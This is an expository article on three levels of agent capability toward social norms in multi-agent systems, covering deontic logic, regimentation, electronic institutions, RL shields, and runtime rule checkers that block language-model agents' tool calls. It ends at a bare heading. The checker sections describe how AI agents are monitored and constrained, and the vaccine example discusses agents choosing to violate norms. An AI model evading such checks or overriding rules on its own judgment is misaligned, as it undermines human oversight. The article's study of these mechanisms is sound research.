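# Norm-unaware, norm-aware and value-aware agents: three levels of agent capability with respect to social norms

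## What the three levels are

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, called agents, that pursue goals and interact in a shared environment, such as bidders in an electronic auction. Since nobody controls all the agents centrally, researchers have borrowed from human societies the idea of a norm, which is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Agents differ in what they can do with norms. A norm-unaware agent does not represent the norm at all, so something outside the agent has to make it comply. A norm-aware agent recognises the norm and can choose whether to comply. A value-aware agent can also reason about the values the norm serves and help make and revise norms.

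*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022), a survey and research agenda on how to govern software agents that act across the Web, sets out this division. It describes the three levels in a single sentence and cites one earlier work for each, so much of their meaning depends on the field's vocabulary.

### Norms and institutions

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition rules one out, and a permission leaves it open. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, abbreviates the three as O, F (for "forbidden") and P, and defines them in terms of one another. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, gives the usual equivalences, among them:

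F p ↔ O ¬p

P p ↔ ¬O ¬p

Forbidding p means obliging agents to keep p from happening, and permitting p means imposing no obligation against it. Most norms hold only under a condition, which is written after a vertical bar. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of older and newer agent systems, gives the example of an agent who must pay the fee if it enters the park, which is written O(pay the fee | enters the park).

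These definitions do not settle whether an action is acceptable when no rule covers it. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe two defaults. Under a permissive default, anything the norms do not forbid is acceptable, while under a restrictive default, only what they expressly permit or require is acceptable. The same rules can therefore lead to opposite answers about an unforeseen case, depending on the default, which none of the rules states.

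A rulebook also needs definitions, which the literature calls constitutive norms. These rules specify when one thing counts as another in a given context. In Alcaraz's example, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. An agent that has observed only someone carrying an item through a door needs such a rule to tell that a ban on stealing applies.

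An explicit norm is written down where agents can read it, while an implicit norm shows only in behaviour. Designers can create implicit norms by hard-coding the right conduct into their agents. Implicit norms can also arise without a designer, though the word "norm" then has a different meaning. *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2019) distinguishes rules of expected behaviour from behaviour that is simply common in a society. Researchers who study the second kind usually say that a norm has emerged when a large enough share of the agents behaves alike, with thresholds from 35 to 100 per cent.

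Common behaviour alone is a weak test for a norm, though. Every animal in a dry landscape may drink at the same water source without any norm being involved. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, take this example from research on animals and add two conditions: the reactions of other community members must keep the pattern in place, and a different community in similar conditions could have settled on a different pattern. Kampik and colleagues mostly use "norm" prescriptively, for obligations, prohibitions and the like, and their three levels are easiest to apply to such norms.

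Norms usually come in groups. Kampik and colleagues use "institution" to mean a coherent set of norms that its makers create and evaluate as a unit. In an auction house, the standard example, a buyer can bid by raising a hand while a lot is on offer, and any other gesture has no effect. The norms attach to roles such as buyer and auctioneer, so every agent in a role has the same rights and duties. In software, an institution often comes with a program that tracks each agent's role and current obligations.

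### Preventing a violation and punishing one

Regimentation makes it impossible to violate a norm, as when a ticket barrier stays shut until the passenger has paid. The alternative is to leave the violation possible and attach a sanction, which is usually a penalty for violating the norm but can also be a reward for complying with it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives an example without a barrier. Passengers ought to pay before they board, and if a guard finds one who hasn't paid and also refuses to pay a fine, the guard should throw that passenger off the train.

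Sanctions need their own rules. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small program. An agent named alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If it misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine. A second norm then obliges another agent, bob, to apply the fine within two seconds or be removed from the system. Punishing is therefore a duty that an agent can neglect, and the designers have to decide what happens when one does. The program also allows an emergency as an excuse, which a shut barrier does not.

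Regimentation is the more secure of the two where it is feasible, but *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes regimenting all actions as often difficult or impossible. Some violations are also justified, and a hard constraint makes no allowance for them. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) give the example of a woman about to give birth, whose partner everyone accepts will speed to get her to hospital. They argue that a norm modelled as a mere constraint has lost what makes it useful. In their view, norms supply expectations for normal circumstances, and their importance becomes apparent when people decide to break them. Morris-Martin and colleagues report a stronger position from Bench-Capon and Modgil, who hold that a system whose agents cannot help complying does not operate through norms at all. If they are right, the lowest of the three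 levels describes agents in a system that is not really normative.

The meaning of "enforcement" varies in this literature. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* uses it only for reactions after the fact, while Yan and colleagues use it for both prevention and sanctions. Kampik and colleagues at one point restrict it to prevention, but their definition of a norm-aware agent mentions "the likelihood of enforcement", which only makes sense if a violation is possible and may bring a penalty.

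### BDI agents

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is one of the most prominent designs for an agent that can choose whether to comply with a norm. Its beliefs are the information it holds about the world, its desires are the states it would like to bring about, and its intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to. The agent perceives its surroundings, updates its beliefs, chooses a goal, commits to a plan and carries it out.

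Because the goal is explicit, the agent can also work out when to give up. In Dignum and Dignum's example, a flight-booking program can stop once it has checked every direct and indirect connection within a sensible corridor, so it will not try to send a traveller from Amsterdam to Paris via Rome.

The BDI design is attractive for research on norms because it keeps beliefs, goals and plans as separate items in the program. A programmer can add norms as another kind of item and let the agent compare them with the rest. However, Kampik and colleagues point out that the design does not guarantee how long a round of deliberation will take, and that norms and privacy preferences may slow it further.

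### The three levels in detail

The levels rank agents only by their reasoning. Kampik and colleagues treat whether the norms are explicit and whether anything monitors compliance as separate properties of a system.

Norm-unaware agents are those that an outside agency may have to regiment. This level draws on *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions* (2005), by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, which presents software that sets the rules of interaction and does not depend on how the participating agents work internally. An agent whose programmer hard-coded compliance may never break a rule and still be norm-unaware, because it has no representation of the rule to consult or make decisions about. An agent that has merely learned which actions are rewarded is also norm-unaware. As Morris-Martin and colleagues observe, an agent that maximises its payoff can settle on the normative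 action without recognising that it is a norm.

Norm-aware agents may choose whether to comply with a norm. According to Kampik and colleagues, the choice depends on how well the norm fits the agent's goals, the penalty for non-compliance, and how likely the penalty is. They cite *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2019), which describes an agent that may violate obligations and prohibitions and justifies its choice of plan by formal argument. Violating a norm is different from being exempt from it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that when an agent gives priority to another goal, the norm still applies and the action remains prohibited.

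Value-aware agents can do all this and can also reason about values, which are general standards, such as health or fairness, by which people judge actions, outcomes and norms as better or worse. Sileno and Zurek point out that conduct either complies with an applicable norm or violates it, but can promote or undermine a value to any degree, so values can be used to rank actions. A norm may also rule out conduct of high value, or fail to promote the values it was introduced to serve, so somebody has to keep checking norms against values. A value-aware agent can help with this by taking part in creating and revising norms.

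Kampik and colleagues here cite *No Pizza for You* (2017), by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, which is about BDI agents that select plans based on their values. Selecting a plan is different from revising a norm, so the citation supports only part of the definition. Other researchers use the term with fewer requirements. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes value-aware agents as artificial moral agents extended to handle the many values that influence human choices, a description that doesn't include making norms.

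Kampik and colleagues say that agents at both upper levels should be able to recognise norms, decide whether to follow them, and adapt their behaviour if so. Yan and colleagues give a similar list and add the ability to recognise which actions a norm affects. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) also requires the agent to detect compliance and violations.

Kampik and colleagues add that such agents may also engage in norm revision. This blurs the boundary, since "such agents" includes the norm-aware ones and their own definition had made revision a mark of the value-aware. The most likely way to reconcile the two statements is that the two kinds of agent revise norms for different reasons. They describe an agent that merely tells a regulator that it wants to take some action without sanction. This amounts to asking for a change in the norms and requires no reasoning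 about values. A norm-aware agent could make such a request because a rule stands in its way, whereas a value-aware agent could object that the rule fails to serve its purpose.

The scheme works best for agents whose designers know what they built into them. Agents based on large language models are harder to classify. Their designers rarely express norms in formal logic; according to *Contemporary Agent Technology*, the norms are in the prompt and in the training that biases the model against harmful output. Dignum and Dignum find that most current systems of this kind lack explicit norms and institutions. Anagnou and Salge add that researchers may not know the mechanisms inside such a model. A language model may well recognise a rule, weigh it and discuss its purpose, but behavioural tests are needed to find out whether it does so reliably, because nobody can tell from its program.

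### The last dose

Kampik and colleagues apply their ideas to a vaccination centre during the COVID-19 pandemic. One agent guards the freezer and releases doses with a robotic arm, another compiles lists of eligible patients, and a physician agent acts on behalf of the doctor. The centre vaccinates elderly and vulnerable people first, and regulations forbid staff to give doses to their close relatives. Once thawed, a dose keeps for only a short time. Suppose one dose is about to expire and the only person present to receive it is a staff member's relative.

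If the centre also obliges its staff to use every dose before it expires, no available action complies with both norms. In Sileno and Zurek's formal sketch, the set of acceptable actions is then empty, which marks an unresolved conflict. But the concern about waste could instead be a goal of the physician agent, or a value that the whole vaccination programme serves. Kampik and colleagues introduce this concern through the norms of the medical profession, such as the Hippocratic Oath, and suggest that an agent that gives the dose may need to prepare a defence against sanctions.

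A norm-unaware agent requests the dose for whoever is present, the freezer's software refuses to release it for a relative, and the dose goes to waste. A norm-aware agent recognises the ban, weighs the benefit of using the dose against the likely penalty, and either lets the dose expire or gives it and accepts the consequences. A value-aware agent can work out that the ban exists to stop staff from favouring their families, and that nobody loses a place in the queue if the dose would otherwise be thrown away. It can decide what to do with this dose and also propose an exception for expiring doses.

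The exception would change the legal position of everyone who came afterwards. In the notation above, the ban is F(give the dose | relative), and the proposal adds P(give the dose | relative, about to expire). Alcaraz calls a norm "defeated" when such an exception applies, and an agent that acts under the exception violates nothing. But the amended rule has a new weakness, because staff who thaw one dose too many at closing time could vaccinate their families without breaking it.

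## Blocking forbidden actions from outside the agent

Regimentation makes a norm-unaware agent comply with norms without requiring changes to its program. The agent proposes an action, a component outside the agent checks it against the norms, and the action reaches the environment only if it passes.

Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, write the check as a filter on a set of actions. In a state s, agent j is capable of certain actions, Cap(j, s). Each norm picks out the actions that are illegal for that agent in that state, and the agent can choose only from what is left:

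Avl(j, s) = Cap(j, s) \ (illegal₁(j, s) ∪ … ∪ illegalₖ(j, s))

The backslash means "without", and the ∪ signs pool the bans of all k norms.

Suppose the physician agent in the vaccination centre can request a dose for a patient on today's list, request one for the doctor's brother, or wait. The ban on vaccinating relatives removes the second option, so the available set is {request for the listed patient, wait}. The agent doesn't need to know the ban exists, because the arm doesn't move if it requests a dose for the brother.

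Some norms depend on what happened earlier. Alechina and colleagues mention a ban on running an experiment before it has ethical approval, and a limit on support requests within a fixed period. They model each norm as a small automaton whose state records the relevant history, so the set of illegal actions also depends on that state. A rule against thawing a new batch while doses from the last one remain would need two states, "batch open" and "no batch open".

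Adding a norm to the filter can shrink the set of available actions or leave it unchanged, but it cannot restore an action. To guarantee that an ambulance can park in its own bay, the designers therefore have to forbid everyone else to park there. Similarly, an exception for expiring vaccine doses has to be written into the ban on relatives. If the designers add it as a separate permission, the ban still removes the action. A new norm can also interfere with an earlier objective, as when a uniform limit of 20 miles per hour slows ambulances too.

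### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution applies the filter to agents' messages. Arcos and colleagues assume that every interaction between agents is a message, or at least carries one, and that only messages sent inside the institution have any effect there. Each outside agent communicates through a governor, a program that belongs to the institution. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes the software that runs such institutions, in which agents never interact directly.

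The designers divide the institution's business into scenes, such as registering goods or running an auction. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are the stages of a conversation. Each arc carries a pattern for a message that moves the conversation to the next stage. When a buyer's agent submits a message, the software checks whether it matches the pattern on an arc out of the current stage, and whether the conditions attached to that arc hold. In an English auction, one condition is that the bid exceeds the last one. If the message passes both checks, the scene moves to the next stage. Otherwise, the software filters the message out. A second graph connects the scenes and determines which ones an agent can enter, given its role and current scene.

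The same software can run any institution specified in the right format, and it accepts agents written in any language. The institution checks only messages, so it does not register anything that happens outside it.

Yan and colleagues object that enforcement by a central authority becomes impractical in large, highly distributed systems. Governors partly answer this objection, because each one serves a single agent. But they still have to share a view of the scene, since two governors cannot both let a bid through if their records of the last bid differ.

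### Social laws

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) asked how designers could decide, before a system runs, which actions to forbid. They imagined a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No programmer could anticipate every encounter, and robots that negotiated at each one would have little time for anything else. A convention such as keeping to the right prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

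Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), with at most one pair for each action. Each pair forbids action a in every state where the condition φ is true. This is the same filter as before, except that the law applies equally to all agents and depends only on the current state.

Shoham and Tennenholtz tried the idea on robots moving around an n by n grid. Their first traffic law makes every robot follow one snaking route through all the cells. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to cross the entire grid to reach a neighbouring cell, which takes on the order of n² steps. A second law is for robots that can detect others one cell away. It sets up one-way lanes on a coarser grid, gives priority at junctions to the robot that arrives first, and prescribes a route inside each block. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a journey that would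 take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n.

A good law has to let the agents do their work as well as prevent collisions, which rules out a ban on all movement. Shoham and Tennenholtz use the term "focal" for the states an agent may need to reach. They call a law useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do.

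Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states, so it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause offers three alternatives, such as "x or y or not-z". It turns the list into a row of states, one for each clause, that an agent has to walk through. The agent can leave a state by an action named after one of the clause's alternatives. But the action "x" works only if the law forbids the action "not-x", and vice versa, so no law can make both work. A useful law therefore amounts to a consistent choice of truth values that satisfies every clause, and a fast general method for finding useful laws would also solve 3-SAT.

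The result is less discouraging because the designers need to compute a law only once. Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if an agent's state breaks down into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

More complex norms take more computation to construct. Alechina and colleagues allow norms to have memory and let designers state objectives about what groups of agents can or cannot bring about. Their method for constructing such a norm takes time bounded by a tower of k + 1 exponentials, where k is the number of times the objective switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". They expect k to be 1 or 2 in typical cases, so the worst-case bound is still doubly or triply exponential.

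Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every programmer obeys the social law, and leave open what happens if some don't. A filter that blocks forbidden actions while the system runs removes the need for that assumption.

### Shields

Rules are harder to enforce in reinforcement learning, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and some of the errors may be dangerous. A shield blocks dangerous actions during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put it. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. It can also come after the learner, where it lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones, and the learner then needs no information about the shield.

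A check on the immediate effect of an action can come too late. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, while every single metre of driving still looks harmless. The shield therefore has to plan ahead. The designers supply a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, and an algorithm treats the two as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that the model allows. Solving the game yields the set W of states from which the system can avoid breaking the rule for ever. If δ(g, l, a) is the state that follows when the system is in state g, observes l and takes action a, then:

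safe(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to one litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Once the valve opens, up to six litres can flow in before it can close again. The shield therefore prevents the learner from opening it when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank would not overflow immediately.

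The shield also interferes as little as possible, removing an action only if a violation could follow in the model. The tests covered grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari submarine game and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game the shield left the learner's performance unchanged, and in the tank the shielded learners found the best policy considerably sooner. The reported times for computing a shield were all two seconds or less, but the models were small, with 602 states in the game for the tank.

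The shield's guarantee holds only as long as the real environment behaves in ways the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one nobody could tell which actions are unsafe in which state. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the agent may keep making unsafe choices if the shield has always corrected them.

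### Rule checkers for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, move money or change a booking. Other software executes these calls, so a checker can sit between the agent and that software.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such checks. A rule specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions to test, and what to do if they hold. In one example, the system asks the user to confirm before any bank transfer to someone who isn't a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or tell the model to reconsider. The last option leaves the decision with the model, so it isn't regimentation.

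Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. The first was a coding agent, which they gave 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79 per cent. In two categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction had asked for. Without those categories the share is 91 per cent, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90. The human inspectors then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, where they flagged 3 of 25 programs.

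The second test used 250 hazardous tasks for a robot arm, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Across ten categories of hazard, the agent without rules completed between zero (liquid spills) and 79 per cent (breakages) of the tasks. With rules, it completed none. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent, so the rules also blocked a little useful work. In the third test, a self-driving system complied with the law in all eight scenarios. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk as in the tests. The results are therefore good evidence that the language can express such rules and that the checker applies them, but weak evidence of how well the method handles hazards that nobody has listed.

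Writing rules takes work, so they also had OpenAI's o1 model write some. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving offences. For the robot, the rules had a precision of 95.56 per cent and a recall of 70.96 per cent, so they missed almost three hazards in ten. The paper also describes the 95.56 per cent as the share of hazardous cases stopped, which cannot be right given the recall. Some of the generated rules protected only the files named in the examples, and one made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

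Delay is a minor problem. In *AgentSpec*, testing the conditions took under three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the customer-service rules of an airline and a shop into Datalog, a logic programming language. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. *VIGIL* (2026) is slower, at 4.38 seconds per run, but 92.5 per cent of that is a single language-model call to translate the rules, and operators can store the translation for reuse. The check itself takes 0.27 seconds.

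Blocking can even help the agent with its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts short Python checks in front of tools that change a database. An agent may be unable to undo a forbidden change, so blocking it can turn a failed task into a successful one.

### What the environment has to supply

In all these systems, the agent only has to submit its proposed actions in a form that the filter can read. Its environment handles everything else.

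The filter has to observe every fact that the norms depend on. The freezer's software can apply the ban on relatives only if it has data on who is related to whom, which a request containing just a patient's name doesn't provide. Such information can be scattered. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, a patient named John is registered at a clinic in one country, wants his vaccination in another, and asks for it early because he looks after a vulnerable relative. The centre has to verify this from records that different organisations hold in different formats. The source of a fact also matters. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, takes facts only from tool results and from what the user has said, so it disregards the model's own assertion that a patient is eligible.

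The filter also has to control the channel through which the action takes effect. Doses leave the store through the robotic arm, so a filter there lets the freezer regiment a norm about releasing them. The arm doesn't give injections, so a norm about who receives one needs some other form of enforcement.

Finally, a machine has to be able to decide whether a proposal violates the norm. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies into four groups by what this decision requires. Policies in the first group can be checked from the current call alone, for example a rule that only authorised staff may request a dose. The second group refers to earlier events, for example a rule that the patient's name must have come from the scheduling system. The third adds a time limit, for example that an authorisation expires after an hour. The fourth concerns the meaning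 of free text, for example a rule that urgent requests need a good reason. Checks on the structure of calls cannot decide whether a proposal violates a policy in this last group.

Vague norms cause problems even when the facts are available. Wang and colleagues gave o1 the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including onto houseplants.

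### Why obligations are harder

Blocking one action normally leaves an agent others, including doing nothing, so it can comply with a prohibition by staying idle. An obligation requires something to happen, and a filter cannot make an agent propose the required action. The Normative Programming Language, which Yan and colleagues extend, reflects this difference. Programmers can build a prohibition from regimentation, but obligation has to be a basic construct.

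Designers can sometimes recast an obligation as a ban on every alternative. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, producers must serve consumers in turn. When it is the third consumer's turn, any delivery that leaves out the third consumer is illegal, so a producer that acts at all has to serve that consumer.

This works because the model makes every agent choose an action at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz make the same assumption, and note that a law may then forbid even the "null" action of doing nothing. Outside such models, a program can stay silent, which leaves the filter with nothing to block. In the software that Esteva and colleagues describe, the institution keeps a list of which agents still have to send which messages in which scenes. It deletes an entry once the agent has sent the message, but no operation makes the agent send it. A scene may have a time-out that moves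 the conversation on even if the buyer has not paid.

When an obligation has a deadline, the shield has to start banning the alternatives at the right time. Suppose the centre must use every thawed dose within six hours. If the ban starts as soon as a dose thaws, the physician agent can't do anything else, such as look up a patient's record. If it starts in the last minute, it may be too late to use the dose because the patient may be an hour away. A shield can calculate the latest safe time to start the ban if its model includes how long each step takes.

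However, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues handle only safety rules, where every violation becomes final at some definite point. They can handle "Use the dose within six hours", which is violated for good if the dose is still unused after six hours, but not "Answer every patient eventually", because a patient who has waited any length of time may still get an answer.

The component outside the agent can also carry out the agent's duty itself. When the water in the tank runs low, the shield opens the valve. One of the driving rules in *AgentSpec* sets a safe following distance as soon as another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead. In the auction house of Arcos and colleagues, the auctioneer charges the winning buyer, so payment doesn't depend on the buyer's willingness. This works only if the component is able to perform the duty. The freezer's arm, for example, could release an expiring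 dose on its own, but someone else would have to inject it.

### When nothing permitted is left

Bans can also remove every available action. This happens with the last dose if the designers rewrite the duty to use it as a ban on doing anything else. In the model of Alechina and colleagues, a system can move forward only by taking an available action, so it then has no next step.

In real software, a filter that refuses a request usually leaves the agent idle and the world unchanged, so the dose expires. Because the filter can block actions but cannot make the agent act, the prohibition in effect overrides the obligation, although no rule gives it priority and nobody weighed the two against each other.

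A shield avoids dead ends. From every state in W, at least one action leads to another state in W, so there is always a safe action as long as the model holds. The algorithm assumes the worst that the model allows. In the vaccination centre, if the model allows that no eligible patient turns up, the only way to be certain of respecting both norms is never to thaw a dose, which means that nobody gets vaccinated. The requirement that a law be useful is meant to exclude such solutions, but under the same pessimistic assumption no law could guarantee that anyone is vaccinated. The designers would have to assume that patients will come, or accept that some doses will go to waste.

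Language-model agents can usually try something else when a call is blocked. In *AgentLTL* (2026), they mostly complied when a checker blocked a call and returned a warning. After a warning about choosing the wrong branch of a procedure, they repeated the choice in 0.16 per cent of cases, and the highest repeat rate for any type of rule was 4.08 per cent. The corrections took about six more tool calls for one model and ten for another. When the checker stopped the run instead, most models made fewer calls or about as many as before, because the stopped runs ended early.

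If there is nothing else to try, the checker can refer the case to a person. The confirmation step in *AgentSpec* does this, and the checker in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) can return "clarify" as well as "allow" or "block". The delay then grows from milliseconds to however long the person takes to answer, and a thawed dose may no longer be usable by then.

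## How an agent finds out which norms are in force

A norm-unaware agent can comply without knowing the rules, because the filter or shield contains them. A norm-aware agent has to know a norm before it can decide whether to comply. Sometimes the institution publishes the norm in a form the agent can read. Otherwise the agent has to infer it from what others do and what they punish.

### From a published rule to a duty with a deadline

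A published norm is usually abstract. It applies to a role rather than a named agent, and to a type of situation rather than a particular moment. Criado Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, separates such norms from their instances, the duties they create in particular cases. The thesis extends the BDI agent with one component for acquiring norms and another for complying with their instances.

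Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, provide a convenient format and example. Their simulated agents collect apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. An obligation has three parts: a condition that triggers it, a condition that fulfils it, and a time limit. One of them reads:

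⟨role(x) = cleaner and dirt > 0.3, cleaned(x), 20 steps⟩

Suppose an agent named ana has the role of cleaner and reads this rule when the river is 22 per cent dirty. It now believes that the norm exists, but it has no duty yet. At step 140 the dirt reaches 31 per cent. The agent replaces x with its own name, adds the time limit to the current step, and forms the belief that ana must clean the river by step 160. If it cleans the river by then, it fulfils this instance of the norm; otherwise it violates it. Either way, the abstract norm remains and will create another duty the next time the river gets dirty. An agent in a different role can hold the same abstract norm without ever acquiring a duty from it.

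An agent can also learn norms from a user's instructions, one sentence at a time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) describes an assistant that handles the medical records of a user named Karli. It stores each of her instructions as a frame with three slots: the context in which the norm is active, the behaviour it covers, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. Before it carries out a plan, it checks whether it can prove that Karli permits the action. If it can't, it treats the action as forbidden by default.

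Karli's instructions may conflict, so the program needs rules of precedence. If she first forbids sharing her records and later allows the assistant to tell her husband about her prescriptions, the permission creates an exception to the ban. If she then repeats the general ban, the newer ban cancels the exception. A narrow ban, such as "do not tell my husband", overrides a broad permission whichever came first. The rules therefore favor secrecy. A new instruction takes effect immediately because it adds a frame, and the program derives everything else from the frames. The program currently uses norms only to check plans, and Olson and colleagues leave it to future work to let an obligation prompt a plan.

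### Inferring a ban from what others avoid

Many social norms have no published text. A newcomer can still infer them with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much an observation should change the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose a new agent in the apple world suspects a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory, and gives this a probability of 10 per cent. It then watches an agent walk past an apple on someone else's land. Say that agents leave such apples alone 90 per cent of the time if the ban exists, and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The update is:

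odds after = odds before × P(observation | ban) / P(observation | no ban)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The observation multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so they become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. A second such observation raises the probability to 50 per cent, a third to 75 and a fourth to 90.

Now suppose that the first thing the newcomer sees is an agent taking the apple and another agent punishing it. The taking counts against a ban, because it happens only 10 per cent of the time under a ban and 70 per cent of the time otherwise. The punishment counts in favour. Say it follows 70 per cent of takings if there is a ban, and 1 per cent if there isn't. The combined ratio is:

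(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.01) = 10

The probability rises from 10 to 53 per cent, slightly more than after two avoidances. If nobody had reacted to the taking, it would have fallen to about half a per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show that punishment is strong evidence of a ban only if agents seldom attack each other for other reasons. If fights over apples were so common that one taker in five was attacked even without a ban, the ratio would be 0.07/0.14, and seeing the same attack would lower the probability of a ban to about 5 per cent.

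Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that work out these likelihoods for themselves. The learner assumes that the others pursue their own rewards while obeying some shared set of norms. For each candidate norm ν, it calculates by planning how valuable each action a would be to another agent in state s if the norm were in force. It then assumes that agents choose valuable actions more often:

P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

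Here Q is the value of the action, which is lower if the action violates the norm. If the other agent had no use for the apple, it is about equally likely to walk past with or without the ban, so the learner's estimate hardly changes.

The experiment had 68 candidate norms, which form about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets, so the learner updated its probability for each norm separately, as if it were the only one. It watched three experienced agents follow five of the norms for 300 steps in each of 13 runs. By the end, it had given at least 95 per cent probability to 83 per cent of the norms in force. Agents that learn norms from sanctions without a model of the environment need millions of steps.

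However, only 32 per cent of the norms the learner had accepted were in force. The share had been 47 per cent a quarter of the way through, so further observation added more false norms than true ones. Some of the false norms were near-duplicates. A duty to clean at 30 per cent dirt implies a duty to clean at 40 per cent, and a learner that treats each norm separately can't detect that one explains the evidence for the other.

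The learner also struggled with an obligation that was hard to fulfil. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to catch the cleaner first and often failed. The learner took these failures as evidence against the norm, and its confidence averaged only 40 per cent after 300 steps. Obligations attached to a role are also harder to observe, because only agents in that role carry them out. In a separate experiment, new agents regularly replaced old ones. A lifespan of 50 steps was enough to pass on a ban on eating too many apples, but even 600 steps did not reliably pass on obligations.

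Alcaraz surveys methods besides Bayesian updating, including inferring norms from the sequences of actions in agents' plans, mining records of past events for prohibitions, and asking peers to confirm a suspected norm.

### Learning from public sanctions

The agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments do not punish each other. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues had earlier built agents that learn norms from records of punishment, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021). Each agent can fire a beam that freezes another agent for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterwards. Whenever one agent has another in range, every agent in the group receives a record of what the first one saw and whether it fired. The record counts as disapproval if the agent fired and as approval if it did not.

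Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network Ψ that estimates how likely a scene c is to provoke disapproval. Training minimises the average error over all M records:

L = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

In this formula, z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. An estimate of 0.9 adds an error of 0.11 if the agent fired and 2.3 if it didn't, so the estimates move towards the actual frequency of punishment. The agents also receive a small reward for punishing where the classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for punishing elsewhere.

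One test was a game in which agents plant berries of three colours, and a colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone gains if the group plants a single colour, but agents disagree about which, and eating is more rewarding than planting. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted, so others can see what it planted. With the classifier, the leading colour filled more than half of the patches on average, and the group earned more. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The classifier therefore learns whatever the group punishes, whether or not the norm is good.

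In a second game, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent's classifier only on the sanctions that agent had witnessed. These agents did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with access to all sanctions. The researchers also had to freeze the classifiers partway through training, or the early gains disappeared. They could not establish why. One possible explanation is that when agents follow the norm, nobody is punished for breaking it, so the classifier receives no more examples and stops classifying the behaviour as forbidden. Freezing prevents this, but it also prevents the classifier from learning about later changes in the norm.

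### Norms and mere regularities

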